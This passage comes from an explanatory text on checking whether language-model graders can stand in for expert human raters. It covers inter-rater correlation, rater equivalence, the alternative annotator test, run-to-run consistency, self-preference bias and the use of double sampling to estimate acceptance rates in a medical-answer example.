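If physicians correlate at 0.48 with each other, a fourth physician would correlate at 0.59 with the average of the other three. A grader that correlates at 0.55 with that average therefore agrees with it less than a fourth physician would, even though 0.55 is higher than 0.48.

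Correlating models with the average of several people, instead of with one person at a time, can reverse a real result. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models and three people rated the same answers to cultural questions. The average correlation was 0.474 between two people and 0.418 between a model and a person. By the formula, the models would correlate at about 0.52 with the average of the three people, so they would appear to agree with people more than people agree with each other. The paper compares the one-to-one figures.

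The human upper limit can also be set too high. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, estimated it by comparing single raters with the combined ratings of all raters, including the rater's own. In the running example, one of the three physicians would correlate at about 0.81 with an average that included their own verdicts. This inflates the limit for a model grader, whose verdicts are not part of the average.

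### How many experts is a grader worth?

Resnick and colleagues measure a grader by its rater equivalence, the number of human raters whose combined judgement does as well as the grader. They draw panels of different sizes from the available ratings, score each panel against raters outside it, and plot the score against panel size. The grader's rater equivalence is the panel size at which this curve reaches the grader's own score. In their illustration, the grader is a classifier that scores higher than one rater and slightly lower than a panel of two, so its rater equivalence is 1.96.

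The table above can serve as such a curve because the correlation between a panel and a single physician is the same whichever one is being tested. A grader that correlated at 0.52 with single physicians would be equivalent to a panel of about one and a half physicians. A grader can do better than any one physician because a physician's verdicts contain a lot of personal noise, and a grader with less noise could be closer to the judgment physicians share.

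The developer would need more ratings to calculate this. Scoring a panel of two physicians requires a third to rate the same answers, and the overlap sample has only two physicians per answer. The method for combining the panel's verdicts also matters, since a bad one lowers the panel's score and makes the grader seem equivalent to more physicians than it is.

### The alternative annotator test

Even a fair comparison doesn't settle how closely a model must match human raters to serve as one. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a pass-or-fail test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three human raters and, in most of their cases, 50 to 100 items.

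1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each item, check whether the grader or the omitted rater agrees better with the remaining raters. A tie counts for both.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the grader does at least as well, and the share on which the omitted rater does.
4. Test whether the grader's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance for the grader's lower cost.
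5. Repeat for every rater, correcting for the number of tests. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three physicians and a grader judge 100 answers. The grader agrees better than the first physician with the other two on 10 answers, the first physician agrees better on 15, and they tie on 75. Counting ties for both, the grader's share is 85% and the physician's is 90%. Calderon and colleagues suggest subtracting an allowance of 0.2 from the physician's share when the human raters are experts, so the grader has to beat 70%, which it does by three standard errors. With an allowance of 0.1, the margin would be one standard error and the grader would not win. A pass therefore doesn't mean that the grader is as good as a physician.

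Most of Calderon and colleagues' results depended on the choice of allowance. The four models they examined passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3 and failed on nearly every one when it was below 0.05. They recommend larger allowances for experts because experts cost more, but a developer checking for dangerous advice might want a smaller one precisely because the task needs experts.

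Two raters are too few because, when one is left out, the test only shows whether the grader matches the remaining rater better than the omitted rater does. If only one expert is available, the researchers suggest recruiting less qualified people and testing whether the grader or the recruits match the expert better. This can justify using the grader instead of the recruits, but not instead of a second expert.

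The test also compares the grader with each person separately, which is awkward when raters split the workload. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts it for changing raters. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human ratings for each, replaces one with the grader's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement, meaning 1 minus alpha, by at most 10%. If alpha among physicians were 0.48, alpha with the grader would have to be reliably above 0.43.

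This version suits the pairing in the running example but still needs three ratings per answer. A third rating for all 120 double-rated answers would take eight hours. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items were often sufficient, though yes-or-no verdicts and few ratings per item require more items.

### How well do graders match people?

Early results were poor in places. In 2024, researchers who compared model judges with dietitians and psychologists warned about using the models for tasks that need expert knowledge. In the same year, Bavaresco and colleagues tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with over 70,000 items. GPT-4o, the best overall, averaged a kappa of 0.28 on categories and a correlation of 0.50 on graded scales. Its kappa ranged from 0.84 on whether a response followed instructions to −0.24 on the safety of conversations.

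On medical safety, kappa was about zero for all the main models, partly because models often gave an explanation instead of a verdict and the researchers replaced unusable replies with random ones. Two other findings are more worrying for the developer. On graded scales, every model matched non-experts better than experts, and models matched people better on human-written text than on machine-generated text.

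Zhao, Oh and colleagues studied a case closer to the running example. Three physicians who specialise in a group of rare lymphatic diseases rated the accuracy of 175 answers from seven models on a five-point scale. The intraclass correlation for a single physician was 0.852. GPT-4 had written the best answers, so the researchers gave these to the automatic graders as references and tested the graders on the other 150. GPT-4's grades correlated at 0.758 with the physicians' average, while BLEU, ROUGE and two similar measures reached only 0.24 to 0.41.

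A fourth physician would have correlated at about 0.90 with that average, so GPT-4 was a weaker grader than a single physician. The estimate is rough because it mixes two kinds of correlation. When the researchers reduced the scale to high and low accuracy, GPT-4's correlation fell to 0.51, which matters to a developer who needs yes-or-no verdicts. Some of its mistakes were dangerous, such as giving high marks to well-organised answers that contained false statements about inheritance.

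For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had professionals from 44 occupations compare models' work with a human expert's. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Two professionals agreed 70.8% of the time, and a grader based on GPT-5 agreed with a professional 65.7% of the time. If one rater called a tie and the other picked a winner, that counted as half an agreement.

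This comparison is fair because it is one-to-one, but the five-point gap is larger than it looks. Choosing between the two pieces of work by coin toss would score 50% here. The professionals were 20.8 points above that and the model grader 15.7, about three quarters as far. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full substitute for professionals.

Newer models come closer. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas on six qualities. They correlated with each other at 0.57, and GPT-6 Astra correlated with them at 0.59. If 0.59 is the average of the model's correlations with each expert, the model agreed with the experts slightly better than they agreed with each other, though with 72 ideas a difference of 0.02 could easily be chance. If 0.59 is the correlation with the experts' mean score, the model did worse than a fourth expert, who would have reached about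 0.67. On soundness, the quality the experts agreed on least, the model agreed with them less than they agreed with each other.

In the broadest recent study, Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on up to 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With one standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 47%, though choosing the method after seeing the results favours the models. With the best methods, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, and the two GPT-5.6 models passed on eight and nine of 17. Every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews with the standard prompt, and none passed on a set about persuasion.

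One dataset had known correct labels, which made it possible to check the test itself. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Omar and colleagues conclude that the task matters more than the choice of model or prompt, so the developer can't assume a grader that passed the test for summaries will also pass it for medical advice.

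### Does a grader agree with itself?

A language model can give different verdicts on the same item because it picks its words partly at random. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran each of three openly available models three times with the same instructions. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between runs, and between each model and people on the chatbot comparisons.

| Grader | Same model, factual consistency of summaries | Same model, comparing chatbots | Model and people, comparing chatbots |
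|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

Agreement between people on the chatbots was 0.48. Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of the comparisons. The researchers had no repeat ratings from people, so the results don't show that models are less consistent than people.

A developer can reduce the variation by switching off the random choice of words, but this doesn't always remove it and doesn't improve the verdicts. On the summaries, Qwen 3's accuracy was 79.4% in an average run, 79.2% with the randomness off and 80.6% with a majority vote of three runs. In the rare-disease study, all the graders ran with the randomness off. Four open models gave identical scores in 50 runs but matched the physicians less well than GPT-4, whose scores still varied slightly. GPT-4o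 was also fairly stable on average, but when it graded one answer that the physicians had rated 5, it gave a 5 in 52% of runs and a 1 in 34%. Repeating the grading a few times would reveal such cases, which are good candidates for a second physician to rate.

### Shared errors and single experts

A model grader may miss the same errors as the model whose answers it rates, especially if one company trained both on similar data. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their GPT-5 grader agreed less with professionals on work by capable OpenAI models. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, model graders usually agreed with specialists about the best system but not about the order of the rest. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings had an average correlation of −0.20 with the specialists'. A jury of several models was only slightly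 better, at −0.07.

Not every grader favours its own model family. In the rare-disease study, several graders scored their own family higher than the physicians did, but they scored the other families higher too. The developer can reduce the risk by choosing a grader unrelated to models A and B, and can check for favouritism by calculating the grader's errors separately for each model.

A grader can also share errors with the physicians, and comparing its ratings with theirs will not detect those errors. Resnick and colleagues give an example in which human labels are right on 90% of items. A perfect classifier would match 90% of the labels, but so would a classifier that is right on only 80% of items, if it repeated all the human mistakes and added an equal number of its own. Similarly, a grader that had learned the outdated dose from old textbooks would look like an excellent second rater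 if the physicians had learned that dose too.

High agreement with one expert also leaves open whether a second expert would apply the rubric the same way. In *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to computer break-ins, graders matched a security expert with a weighted kappa of 0.94, which supports only the claim that they apply the rubric as this expert does. Panels of people who agreed well among themselves have ranked the same systems differently from other panels.

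*LexRubric* (2026), a test of legal writing, compared its grader with each of three legal experts and found an average kappa of 0.59. Using three experts makes the result less dependent on one person, but whether 0.59 is excellent or poor depends on how well lawyers agree with each other on the same points. The experts' work on 50 tasks cost about $221, so measuring that agreement need not be expensive.

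Agreement among graders is no substitute for agreement with experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five graders disagreed most. On a set of summaries, alpha among the graders rose by 0.07, but their agreement with experts did not detectably change.

### Reaching answers that no expert would read

The best argument for graders is that, although their ratings are imperfect, answers would often go unrated without them. Suppose the developer has 6,000 further answers and can pay physicians to read only 400 of them, picked at random. A grader reads all 6,000 and accepts 85%.

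| In the random sample | Answers | Physicians accept |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 340 | 306 (90%) |
| Grader rejects | 60 | 24 (40%) |

The developer can correct the grader's figure by double sampling, as with the adjudicated answers earlier. The estimated acceptance rate is 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 82.5%.

The physicians' 400 verdicts alone give the same 82.5%, with a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. Adding the grader's 6,000 verdicts reduces the standard error only to 1.7 points, about as much as 100 more physician verdicts would. Yet kappa between the grader and the physicians is 0.47, about the same as between two physicians. With a grader that correlated with physicians at 0.8, the 400 physician verdicts would give an estimate as precise as about 1,000 would alone. Without any physician verdicts, the developer would have a very precise estimate of 85% and no way of knowing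 that it was too high.

Rankings can tolerate more grading error because random mistakes average out over many answers. In the rare-disease study, the GPT graders' rankings of the six remaining models differed from the physicians' by at most about one reversed pair out of 15. A grader's bias toward one model doesn't average out, so models A and B need separate corrections.

Grading all 6,000 answers helps most in finding bad ones. The grader rejects 900, and physicians would consider about 540 of those unacceptable, compared with about 160 of 900 answers picked at random. But they would also consider about 510 of the 5,100 accepted answers unacceptable.
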